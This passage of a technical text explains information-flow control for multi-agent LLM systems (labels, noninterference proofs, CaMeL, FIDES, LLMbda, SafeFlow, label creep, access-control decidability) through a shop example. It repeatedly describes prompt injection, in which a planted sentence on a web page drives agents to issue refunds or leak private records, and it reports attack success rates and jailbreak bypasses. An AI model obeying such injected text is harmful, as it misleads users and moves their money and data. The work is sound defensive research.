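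| `read_order` returns the record | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
| research writes to the refund agent | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |

The order record would be trusted on its own, but it becomes untrusted here because the research agent chose the order number after reading the page. The page may therefore have determined which record came back.

The refund agent's context now has the label of the handoff message. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A tool call with serious consequences may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted, so the system refuses `issue_refund`. A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data, so the system would also refuse to post the message on the shop's public help forum.

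Swapping the two reads gives the same final label but stops the agent earlier. If the research agent reads the private record first, the second policy blocks its next call to `open_page` because the URL is private. To let the agent look up parcels, the shop would have to give the parcel number its own public label and keep the rest of the record out of the agent's context.

The labels must also stay with the text when one agent hands it to another. In Costa and colleagues' system, a user message is trusted and public by default. If a framework delivered the research agent's text to the refund agent as an ordinary user message, these defaults would replace the text's untrusted and secret labels. The same would happen if the agents shared a stored conversation that kept the text without its labels.

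### Computing the labels before a run

The same calculation works on the delegation graph. Let s(v) be the label of any data that node v brings in, such as (untrusted, public) for `open_page`. The checker looks for the lowest labels that satisfy

L(v) = s(v) ⊔ L(u₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(u_k)

where u₁ to u_k are the nodes with an edge into v. It starts with s(v) everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. Each label can rise at most twice, from trusted to untrusted and from public to private, so the calculation ends even if the graph contains loops.

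In the support system, the refund agent gets the label (untrusted, private) because it can receive text from research. That would rule out every refund, including those that come straight from triage. The checker can avoid this by searching over pairs of a node and a label, as it did with the states of the screening automaton. The pair (refund; trusted, public) represents the direct chain, and (refund; untrusted, private) represents the chain through research. Only the second breaks the refund policy. With four labels, each node has at most four pairs, so the search remains fast. AgentFlow's search for paths from a prompt to a tool resembles this calculation with a single label.

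### Noninterference

Labels and rules are only useful if they guarantee something about what the program does. The usual guarantee is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked on it, noninterference between two security domains means that nothing done in one can influence the outputs later visible in the other.

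To state it precisely, write x ∼ₙ y if the inputs x and y agree on all data whose labels may flow to n. They may differ in everything else. A deterministic program P has noninterference if, for every label n,

x ∼ₙ y implies P(x) ∼ₙ P(y)

If n is (trusted, private), the comparison covers all trusted data. When x and y differ only in the text of the delivery page, every trusted output must therefore be the same for both, including the refund. If n is (untrusted, public) and x and y differ only in the customer's home address, every URL the agent requests must be the same for both.

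Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs, so nobody can tell from a single run whether a program has it. For example, a page visit looks the same in the log whether or not a private record determined it. Systems therefore enforce stricter rules about labels and rely on a proof that those rules imply noninterference.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Changing the page must not change how likely each trusted output is.

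### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Like λ_A, it is based on the lambda calculus, but each of its values has a label. It also treats the conversation with the model as part of the program's state, with its own label.

| Expression | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| `send e` | adds the value of `e` to the conversation as a prompt |
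| `recv` | samples the model's reply, parses it as code and runs it |
| `@e` | does `send e`, then `recv` |
| `fork e` | runs `e` on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original |
| `clear` | empties the conversation |

When a program sends a value, the conversation's label rises to at least the value's label. Code from the model's reply runs under the conversation's label, and nothing the code computes can have a lower one. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on what the model writes.

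With `fork` and `clear`, an agent can consult a model about a hostile page without letting the page into its main conversation:

```
let status = fork (
  let _ = clear in
  @("When will this parcel arrive? " + page)) in
...
```

The copy starts empty, reads the page and disappears, leaving only the untrusted value `status`. The main conversation stays trusted as long as the program doesn't send `status` to it. With `fork` alone, the copy would also contain any order record in the main conversation, so `status` would be private too. With `clear` alone, the program would lose its main conversation and keep the page in the new one.

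The dual-LLM pattern separates a planning model from a reader model that has no tools. CaMeL and FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, build this pattern into their design, whereas in LLMbda a developer can add it in a few lines where needed.

### The main theorem

Some runs never produce a result because they loop forever or a check stops them, so the probabilities of the possible results can add up to less than one. Garby and colleagues call two such lists of probabilities, μ and ν, compatible if some third list ω is at least as large as both at every result and adds up to at most one.

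The theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI), states that for every label m, two inputs that agree on everything visible at m give compatible probabilities for the results visible at m.

Suppose two runs differ only in the web page:

| Trusted result | Page A | Page B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| refund | 50% | 55% |
| no refund | 40% | 40% |
| none, since the run doesn't finish | 10% | 5% |

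The smallest possible ω assigns 55% to a refund and 40% to no refund. These add up to 95%, so the two lists are compatible. If every run finished and the refund rate was 90% for page A and 10% for page B, ω would need 90% for each result. The total would be 180%, so the theorem rules this out.

If runs always finish, compatible lists must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing. A hostile page can therefore stop a legitimate refund by making the run fail, but it can't redirect the refund.

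The proof constructs ω using a second way of running programs, which replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label rises beyond what m can see.

1. Skipping a computation can't make a run less likely to finish, so the skipping version gives every visible result at least its original probability.
2. The skipping version never looks at the data on which the two inputs differ, so it gives the same probabilities for both.
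3. Those probabilities add up to at most one, so they can serve as ω.

The theorem covers only a single run. If the shop's own software restarted every failed run and reacted to the failure, it could leak a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, whose retry loop is ordinary Python outside the component that tracks labels.

LLMbda also has an `endorse` expression, which marks untrusted data as trusted and so gives up some protection against hostile text. The insulated version of the theorem still guarantees that secrets can't influence public results, whatever the attacker writes and however the program uses `endorse`. In the shop example, a careless endorsement could cause a wrong refund but couldn't expose a home address.

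### What the Lean proof covers

The researchers checked all of this in the proof assistant Lean. They also wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean and proved that its results have the probabilities the theorem describes. Their proof covers the program that calls the language model, whereas in many verified designs the proof covers a model of the system and a separate program does the work.

The network request itself is outside the proof, as is everything beyond it. The result relies on these conditions:

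- The probability of each reply depends only on the conversation sent to the model, and the replies are independent draws. A model provider that carried memories from one conversation to another would break this.
- The developer has labelled every source correctly. If `read_order` returns a customer's delivery note as trusted, the theorem protects the wrong boundary.
- Every tool that can do harm checks the labels of its arguments.
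- All data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a real payment service is not.

The proof doesn't assume that the model is honest or resists injection, and it places no condition on the code that parses the model's replies. It holds for every program in the language, including those that a model writes during a run. Developers therefore know before deployment that no run can break the guarantee, but because the labels are checked at runtime, they don't know which legitimate refunds the checks will stop.

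### What CaMeL and FIDES fix in advance

CaMeL fixes the plan before any outside text arrives. Its interpreter then labels each value and checks the labeled values against a policy before each tool call. A web page can supply values but can't add a step. If a plan fails, however, the planning model writes another one using error messages that may reflect outside data. CaMeL censors these messages, but no theorem covers the censorship.

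In FIDES, the model chooses each tool call after seeing earlier results, so the operator can't fix a plan in advance, only the loop around the model, the source labels and the policies. When a tool result has a higher label than the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The research agent could then pass a delivery page to another tool without reading it. If the agent needs to know what the page contains, FIDES can query a separate model that has no tools.

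| | Fixed before outside text arrives | Decided during the run | Proven guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | the plan, unless it fails; the policies | labels; whether each call may run | none |
| FIDES | the agent loop, source labels and policies | the next tool call; labels; whether it may run | explicit secrecy |
| LLMbda | the language's rules | the program, if a model writes it; labels | noninterference (TIPNI) |

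Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference. It requires only that private data can't change the public results of any fixed sequence of steps. It doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which sequence the agent took. Costa and colleagues chose it because noninterference would, in effect, forbid every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything private. Their proof treats the language model as deterministic.

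### Measurements of the cost

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

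Hiding data in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With OpenAI's o1, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers judged that none was a real violation. The result is limited evidence of how well FIDES would work in practice, because they had labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo uses for an injection, and a business doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

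*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites CaMeL's original result of 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they had written in LLMbda.

| Banking tasks completed, no attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
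| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, checks always on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Randori first tests its plan on artificial data and corrects any mistakes there, so its retries never depend on outside text. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

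Randori's advantage over CaMeL is hard to interpret. It enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data in its plans. With 16 tasks, the margins of error are also around 20 percentage points. All of its tools are simulations inside LLMbda.

The reruns also show that most of CaMeL's measured protection came from writing the plan before reading outside text, rather than from checking labels. With its policy checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the plan for the user's task would never contain the call that the attacker needed. Turning the checks on stopped every remaining attack but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit fixed plans, so an attacker who studied the plan might get more past an unchecked version.

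Two other papers from 2026 measured FIDES or its policy. One of them, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforced FIDES's policy through its own system, alongside a filter that limits the agent's tools. The agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 62.5% under a policy based on where each value came from and 83.7% with the filter alone. Both policies kept the attack success rate below 1%.

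*APPA* reports more successful attacks on a different benchmark, where two FIDES configurations allowed between 5.0% and 30.8% of attacks under one set of prompts. The paper cautions that its results apply only to the policies it tested. On another of its benchmarks, for example, those policies did not express requirements such as an exact recipient or a payment that happens only once. Such requirements concern per-call authorization, which a trust label doesn't settle.

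### Delegations made under untrusted influence

So far the labels have protected tool calls. A handoff can also pass on authority, and the decision to pass it on may depend on hostile text.

Suppose the research agent's report to the triage agent repeats the planted sentence, and the triage agent responds by giving the refund agent a payment token. The token is valid and no broader than the triage agent's own, so the narrowing rule holds at every step. But text from the web page caused the delegation, and a service that checks only the token will still make the payment.

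Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, study programs that change who trusts whom while they run. Their language, FLAC, describes authority and information flow with the same terms. For a principal p, which can be a person or a program, p→ is the authority to learn whatever p can learn, and p← is the authority to influence whatever p can influence. Writing a ≽ b when a has at least the authority of b, data labelled p may flow to a place labelled q when

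q→ ≽ p→ and p← ≽ q←

In words, q may learn everything that p may learn, and p may influence everything that q may influence.

Under this definition, a new delegation can make a forbidden flow legal, because the relation ≽ depends on who has delegated authority to whom. If the shop delegates its influence over refunds to the research agent, the research agent's text satisfies the condition on the right and can trigger refunds. An attacker who can cause that delegation doesn't have to break the flow rule.

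A delegation therefore needs the same check as a payment. Arden and colleagues prove that in FLAC, code running under untrusted influence can't leak or corrupt protected data or subvert the authorization mechanism. More trusted code can disclose data deliberately, but attackers can't influence those disclosures. These guarantees hold for every program that passes FLAC's type checker, so a developer can have them before the program runs.

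In the support system, the triage agent's context becomes untrusted when the research agent's report arrives, and the system should then refuse to issue a payment token. The triage agent could instead delegate before it reads the report, based only on the customer's screened request. The page then couldn't cause the delegation, but the refund agent would still have to reject any untrusted text about the amount.

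A delegation can leak information too. In one of Arden and colleagues' examples, Alice shares a photo by giving her friends a token for it. Each friend who uses the token reveals the friendship to the company that hosts the photo. Similarly, if the shop delegated only suspected fraud cases to an outside service, the handoff alone would reveal that the shop suspected fraud.

### SafeFlow's test across several agents

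AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so the results above provide little evidence about whether labels survive delegation. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests this with workflows of 3 to 10 nodes. It focuses mainly on harmful requests that look innocent once a planner has divided them up. For example, one agent reads a secret file, another rewrites its contents and a third emails the result.

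SafeFlow uses seven labels instead of four. Two mark protected sources such as passwords, four mark dangerous actions such as sending data outside, and one marks attempts to override instructions. The system holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole workflow. Several of its steps depend on a language model:

| Step | Decided by |
| --- | --- |
| Label the user's request | **a language model**, with some rules about tools |
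| Divide the request into subtasks | **a language model** |
| Copy labels along handoffs, messages and tool results | fixed code |
| Work out what each agent was doing, from messages and tool records | **a language model** |
| Hold back irreversible actions | fixed code |
| Release or block them | fixed rules |

In SafeFlow, a model's explanation can't remove a label, but a model can fail to assign one, and the fixed rules will then approve the action. SafeFlow therefore has no noninterference theorem.

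Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 69.3% of cases without a defence and in 12.7% with SafeFlow. With three other defences, the success rate was between 27.5% and 45.7%. SafeFlow completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 93.6% to 96.5% without a defence. It added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

Attacks that were visible only in the combined work of several agents succeeded more often than those visible in one place, by 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points depending on the benchmark. Dai and colleagues tested labels at handoffs more directly by letting only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to the next. The success rate of attacks rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, although each agent could still detect its own dangerous actions.

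Attackers succeeded more often when they disguised their requests. With the most effective published jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safety training, 32.3% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that the researchers designed to hide the labels, split the work further or disguise the tools succeeded 22.7% of the time on average.

Unlike SafeFlow, the support system doesn't have to depend on a model for its most important labels. The shop knows before any run that `open_page` returns text from outsiders and that `read_order` returns private records. It can attach those labels to the tools in code, so a cleverly worded message can't change them.

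## Label creep and the rules for lowering a label

Under the join rule, an agent's context can change from trusted to untrusted and from public to private, but never back. Over a long task, the untrusted and private labels spread until they block useful work, a problem called label creep.

### One conversation, four handoffs

Suppose the research agent now reports back to the triage agent, so no payment right has to pass through the research agent. A customer makes three requests in one conversation, and every agent keeps its context throughout.

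| Event | Triage | Research | Refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| customer asks about a parcel; triage hands over to research | trusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| research opens the delivery page | trusted, public | untrusted, public | trusted, public |
| research reads the order record | trusted, public | untrusted, private | trusted, public |
| research reports to triage | untrusted, private | untrusted, private | trusted, public |
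| customer cancels a different order; triage hands over to refund | untrusted, private | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
| customer asks about a third parcel; triage hands over to research | untrusted, private | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |

The system blocks the refund for the cancelled order, although the delivery page was unrelated to the refund. It also blocks the next call to `open_page`, because the URL would carry the private label of the research agent's context. After four handoffs, the support system can no longer pay out money or look up parcels. A new session would reset the labels, but the agents would lose the conversation.

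The refund fails because the triage agent's model read the research report before choosing the handoff. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem.

The join rule is usually right at a single call. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that the model's output did not use 12% to 14% of the inputs. The join rule therefore adds a needless label for about one input in eight, and no later call corrects the error.

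### Simulating the spread of labels

A developer can slow label creep by changing which agents talk to each other. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much this helps. Their group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison modelled three things:

- **Agents** are the nodes of a graph, with an edge between any two that can communicate. If two agents have no edge, their messages take the shortest path through others.
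- **A task** is a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of earlier ones. The simulation generates these dependencies at random and gives each call to a random agent.
- **Labels** are either low or high. Some calls introduce the high label, and an agent that makes such a call or receives or relays highly labelled text keeps the label for the rest of the task.

The loss for a task is

loss = (calls that introduce or run under the high label) / (all calls)

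Some loss is unavoidable, since a task with four sensitive calls out of 20 loses at least 20%. The researchers therefore also ran each task on an ideal graph, which has a direct edge between two agents exactly when one needs the other's output. The excess loss is the loss on the real graph minus the loss on the ideal one.

The main experiments used five agents with tools and 1,000 task graphs, each with 20 tool calls. With four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star (every message goes through a central agent), 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent can reach every other directly, had no excess loss.

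The differences arise because agents relay messages. In a star, the central agent picks up the high label from the first sensitive message it forwards, then passes it on with every later message. In the support system, the triage agent becomes such a hub once the research agent reports back to it. The arrangement that keeps payment rights away from the research agent therefore spreads the research agent's labels further.

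Across nine kinds of graph, loss tended to be lower in graphs with higher density (the share of possible edges that exist), with a rank correlation of −0.96, and higher in graphs with longer average paths between agents, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both correlations compare nine averages, so they are better evidence for the ordering than for the exact strength of the relationship.

Denser graphs have more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a ring has 5, but with 20 agents a mesh has 190 and a ring has 20. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random graphs as a compromise, and note that one of their settings needs 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. However, the five-agent graph they generated with that setting had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer links.

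Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, because separate contexts limit how far labels spread. Limiting the sensitive calls to a few agents reduced it too. The shop could do both by splitting the research agent into one agent that reads orders and another that opens pages. The second agent could keep opening pages as long as it received nothing private.

The simulation used no language model. It counted calls made under a high label, but a real policy would block only some of those calls, so the percentages don't predict how many tasks would fail. The simulation does show that a better layout can't remove the problem, since even the ideal graph places calls under a high label when they introduce no sensitive data themselves. The system needs a rule for lowering labels to recover those calls.

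### A screen that raises trust

The shop could screen the delivery page and endorse the text that passes, making it trusted. In LLMbda, the agent language with the noninterference theorem, `endorse` applies to a single value. It changes the value's trust label but not its text, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). It can't lower secrecy, and it has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it. Without that last condition, text on a page could lead an agent to endorse that page.

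A static checker can still compute labels on the delegation graph. At an endorsing node, it sets trust to "trusted" regardless of the input and leaves secrecy unchanged. Its verdict then depends on every endorsing node, so it should list those nodes with the verdict.

What remains provable about the refund depends on what the screen lets through. Let s(x) be the screen's output for page x, which is either some text or a rejection, and suppose that the page can reach the refund agent only through the screen. For two pages x and y,

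s(x) = s(y) implies the same probability of each refund

apart from runs that don't finish. If the screen extracts a delivery date and discards everything else, this is a strong guarantee, because all pages with the same date have the same effect. If the screen is a filter that passes text unchanged, it guarantees little. Two different pages that pass have different outputs, so the condition never applies to them, and a planted sentence that gets past the filter may cause any refund the refund agent is able to make. To rule that out, the theorem needs the extra assumption that the filter stops every harmful page.

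Endorsement leaves the guarantee for secrets intact. For deliberate releases of secrets, Costa and colleagues point to a weaker property, robust declassification. If the system releases private data only when the call comes from a trusted context, a hostile page can't cause the release. Under this rule, the shop could send a parcel number to the delivery company as long as the research agent hasn't yet read the company's page.

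### Replies from a short list

The research agent may need only one fact from the delivery page. When FIDES queries its separate model about the page, it can use constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only answers from a fixed list. For a parcel, the list might contain "delivered", "in transit", "delayed", "lost", "damaged", "returned", "held at customs" and "unknown".

A choice among eight values carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever the page contains. A planted sentence can change which word comes back but can't travel any further. FIDES keeps the untrusted label on the answer and adds the answer's type to it, with types ordered by how much they can carry:

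yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

Each tool's policy then specifies which types the tool accepts. A shop might let `issue_refund` depend on an untrusted word from the list but never on untrusted free text.

With this design, the shop can prove that the page affects the rest of the run only through one of eight words. A checker can follow each word as a separate branch and see what it permits. This check matters more than the number of bits, because if the shop issues a refund whenever the answer is "lost", a hostile page can cause a refund with that one word, although it can't change the amount or the account.

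The limit applies to each reply, so ten replies can carry 30 bits, enough to distinguish over a billion messages. Bounding the whole run therefore requires a limit on the number of queries. If the rest of the system can also see that a query failed, there are nine outcomes and the limit per reply rises to about 3.2 bits. The list of choices must also come from a trusted context, or an attacker could add a bank account to it.

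Short replies limit leaks in the same way. A yes/no answer about a private record reveals at most one bit, but someone who asks 20 such questions could single out one home address among a million.

### Approval of one action

A person can also allow an action that the labels would block. If the program ties the approval to the complete call, the shop can then prove that every refund from an untrusted context follows an approval of that exact refund, but not that the person understood the case. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit, and of attackers who deceive the reviewer directly.

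Label creep makes this fatigue worse. In the conversation above, every refund after the research report would need approval, even those the delivery page could not have affected. A reviewer who sees many harmless requests may not look closely at a harmful one.

An approval should leave the label of the agent's context unchanged. If one approval changed the triage agent's context back to trusted, a planted sentence still in that context could cause a second refund without review. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and avoids this problem with single-use releases. Each release covers one agent, one destination and one exact piece of content, and is tied to the versions of the source data and the policy.

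*Agent libOS* uses classifiers, programs that judge whether text is harmful, only to block an action or request further review. A classifier's approval is never enough to permit an action, so its mistakes can't allow a flow that the labels forbid. *Agent libOS* doesn't claim to guarantee noninterference, and it can't control what a recipient does with released data.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

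All of these methods treat the label as correct and make an exception to it. Another approach gives the model's output fewer labels by keeping only those of the inputs that influenced it.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which looks for such influence in the records of finished runs. For each sensitive tool call, it works back to the outside texts that could have reached the call, including texts that an agent stored in memory days earlier. It then checks for

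1. an exact marker that it had added to the outside text,
2. shared wording between the text and the call's arguments,
3. similar meaning, first for the whole text and then for parts of it.

If none of these is found, a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the call with a neutral placeholder in place of the text. This test is for situations like the parcel case, where the planted sentence causes a refund but none of its words appear in the call.

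The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Outside text influences the sensitive call in half of them.

| | Flows found (of 200) | Flows missed | False alarms (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 |
| FIDES baseline | 108 | 92 | 106 |

NeuroTaint's precision was 92.1% and its recall 93.5%. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory later, and the other three involved influence on the agent's choice of action. The baseline's low score is weak evidence about conservative labels, which should miss almost nothing within one session. In four of the frameworks, the baseline raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios, which may be due to how the researchers connected it.

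For an audit, finding 93.5% of flows is useful. For lowering labels, the other 6.5% would break the proof. A sound rule may drop a label only if the input had no influence at all, and an estimate near zero doesn't establish that. Several common measures can be close to zero for an input that decided the outcome:

- **Removing one input at a time.** Suppose two web pages contain the same planted sentence. Removing either page leaves the refund in place because the other still causes it, so the test clears both. On duplicated content, a removal test in the *Sightline* experiments scored between 54.0 and 68.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.
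- **Measuring sensitivity.** Some methods calculate how much a tiny change to the input would shift the probability p of the chosen output. The result contains the factor 1 − p. If the model chooses a refund with 99.9% probability, the factor is 0.001, even if the page alone made the model so certain.
- **Measuring attention.** Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. *Sightline* includes a machine-checked proof that an input which receives almost no attention can still decide the output.

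The *Sightline* tool learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. When set to miss 1% of true flows, it missed about 1% and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. But the target is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker can try many versions of a page until the tool misses a flow from one of them.

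*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on influence. It adds small random changes to the numbers that represent one part of a prompt, and bounds how much the model's next token reveals about those changes. The bound covers one fixed prompt and becomes exact only as the changes shrink towards zero. An attacker can replace a whole sentence, which is a large change, so the bound doesn't establish noninterference.

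### Asking again without the untrusted text

An estimate can be wrong without making the label wrong if the system uses it only to decide what to leave out of a second query. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, a paper mainly from Microsoft, propose this procedure:

1. Query the model with the full context and record its reply.
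2. For each less restrictive label, remove every text above that label and calculate how likely the model would be to give the same reply.
3. Choose a label at which the reply remains nearly as likely.
4. Query the model again with only the remaining texts, and return the new reply with the chosen label.

The new reply can't contain anything from the removed texts, because the model never received them in the second query. If step 2 underestimates a page's influence, the customer may get a worse answer, but it will still have the right label.

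In the conversation above, the system could remove the research report before the triage agent handles the cancellation. The customer's messages alone would lead to the same handoff, so the refund agent would receive a trusted request and could pay the refund. In the parcel case, the customer asked only about a delivery. Without the planted sentence, the model would have no reason to start a refund, so the original handoff would keep its untrusted label and the system would refuse the payment.

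Siddiqui and colleagues tested the procedure on Llama-2, a model family from 2023. On 64 artificial questions with 14 documents each, it found exactly the right labels 86% of the time. On questions about news articles, a better label was possible in 647 cases, and the smaller model found one in 57% of them and the larger model in 39%. In 20 short agent conversations where the label could be improved, the smaller model improved it in 17 and the larger in 19. The procedure left out a needed source in about 23% of the news questions where the smaller model improved the label, which could make the answer wrong but not the label.

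The extra queries take time. A few are enough when there are only two labels, but with many unrelated labels, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

The full context still determines whether the system finds an acceptable lower label, so a small information flow remains. An attacker could fill a page with distracting text so that the first reply depends on it, and the system would keep the untrusted label and block a legitimate refund. With private data, an observer may learn something about the record that the system removed by seeing whether a public reply appears.

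## Conditions under which the analysis fails

The proofs about the support system describe it as it was when the developer checked it. They rely on four assumptions: the agents and their rights stay fixed, the components keep behaving as they did during the check, the graph contains every channel, and the screen catches the attacks it is meant to catch.

### Agents that create other agents

The deletion test and the search for agents that can receive a payment token both need a complete list of agents. But an orchestrator may start a new agent for each subtask and choose its tools at that moment, or find another company's agent in a directory. The graph has no node for such an agent, so the checker can't detect whether a right reaches it.

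Operating-system researchers studied this problem in the 1970s. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer's permissions as an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (such as a running program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects can also be objects. A command tests whether certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed sequence of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For the shop, two commands might be:

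```
command start_helper(a, b)
  create subject b
  enter delegate into (a, b)
end

command pass_pay(a, b, refunds)
  if pay in (a, refunds) and delegate in (a, b)
  then enter pay into (b, refunds)
end
```

`start_helper` lets any agent start a helper and delegate to it. `pass_pay` lets an agent that may pay refunds pass that right to any agent it can delegate to.

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. The safety problem is to decide whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting matrix, can leak a given right. Here the right to pay can easily leak, because the triage agent can start a helper and give it that right. But Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

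Their proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof builds an access matrix that imitates a given machine:

1. A subject represents each tape cell that the machine has visited. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
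2. A right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position has one more right, which represents the machine's state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. It tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and enters the new state at the neighbouring subject.
4. If the machine moves beyond the last visited cell, the command also creates a new subject.
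5. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety problem would therefore also solve the problem about Turing machines, which is impossible.

Creating subjects supplies the unlimited tape that a Turing machine needs. Without creation, the number of possible access matrices is finite, so a search always ends. But Harrison and colleagues showed that this version is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. A limit on the number of agents would therefore make the problem decidable but not necessarily easy.

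A search can still find a leak by trying longer and longer sequences of commands. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes heuristics that speed up such a search. If no leak exists, the search may run forever, so it can help an auditor find faults but can't give the shop proof that there are no leaks.

The undecidability result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners decide who may use their resources. They give an algorithm that decides safety for one well-known scheme of this kind in time cubic in the size of the input.

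They also correct the 1976 paper, which deleted trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis. A trusted subject that starts no harmful change itself may still serve as an intermediary for others. If a checker deleted the triage agent because the shop trusts it, the checker would miss every route that passes through that agent.

### Restrictions that make leaks decidable

The take-grant model replaces arbitrary commands with four fixed rules. Its graph has an edge from x to y for the rights x has over y, which can include "take" and "grant".

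| Rule | Condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take | x may take from y, and y has a right over z | x gains that right over z |
| Grant | x may grant to y, and x has a right over z | y gains that right over z |
| Create | x is an active subject | x creates a new node and gains any rights over it |
| Remove | x has a right over y | x gives up that right |

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that safety in such a model can be decided in time linear in the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of nodes.

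The rules let rights travel in unexpected directions. Suppose the triage agent may take rights from the research agent, but the research agent may not take any from triage. The right to pay seems out of the research agent's reach, but four permitted steps deliver it:

1. Research creates a folder that it may take from and grant to.
2. Triage takes from research the right to grant to the folder.
3. Triage grants the folder the right to pay.
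4. Research takes the right to pay from the folder.

The triage agent has to cooperate, but a planted sentence might persuade it to. A cautious checker should therefore assume that all agents cooperate. Then the direction of a take or grant edge between two agents doesn't matter, and every right in a connected group of agents can reach every agent in the group. A checker can find these groups with an ordinary graph search. Routes through passive objects, such as files, require a few more conditions.

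The price is flexibility. Because the rules are fixed, the shop can't add a condition such as "only after screening".

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes another decidable class that suits agents better. It has two restrictions. First, a new subject never has more rights than its creator, which is the narrowing rule for tokens. Second, if subjects of type A can create subjects of type B, then type B can't create type A, either directly or through its descendants. For example, if orchestrators can start research agents, research agents can't start orchestrators.

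Developers can adopt both restrictions by defining agent templates. The code fixes each template's tools and handoffs, and the model chooses only when to start an agent and what task to give it. A single node can then represent all agents from one template. For agents that run one after another, every real path still has a matching path in this graph, so the deletion test remains sound for any number of agents. The test may raise false alarms because the graph merges research agents that never communicate.

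An agent from an outside directory has no template. The checker can add one node for all such agents, treating their replies as untrusted and anything sent to them as disclosed. The induction proof about token chains doesn't require a list of agents, so it still limits what an outside agent can do with the shop's token, but not what it can do with other credentials it holds.

### Components that change after the check

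The freshness proof depends on the event assigned to each tool, and the authority proofs depend on which agents hold which credentials. These facts can change without any edit to the shop's own code. The operator of a remote tool can replace the program behind it, or an administrator can give a database account wider permissions.

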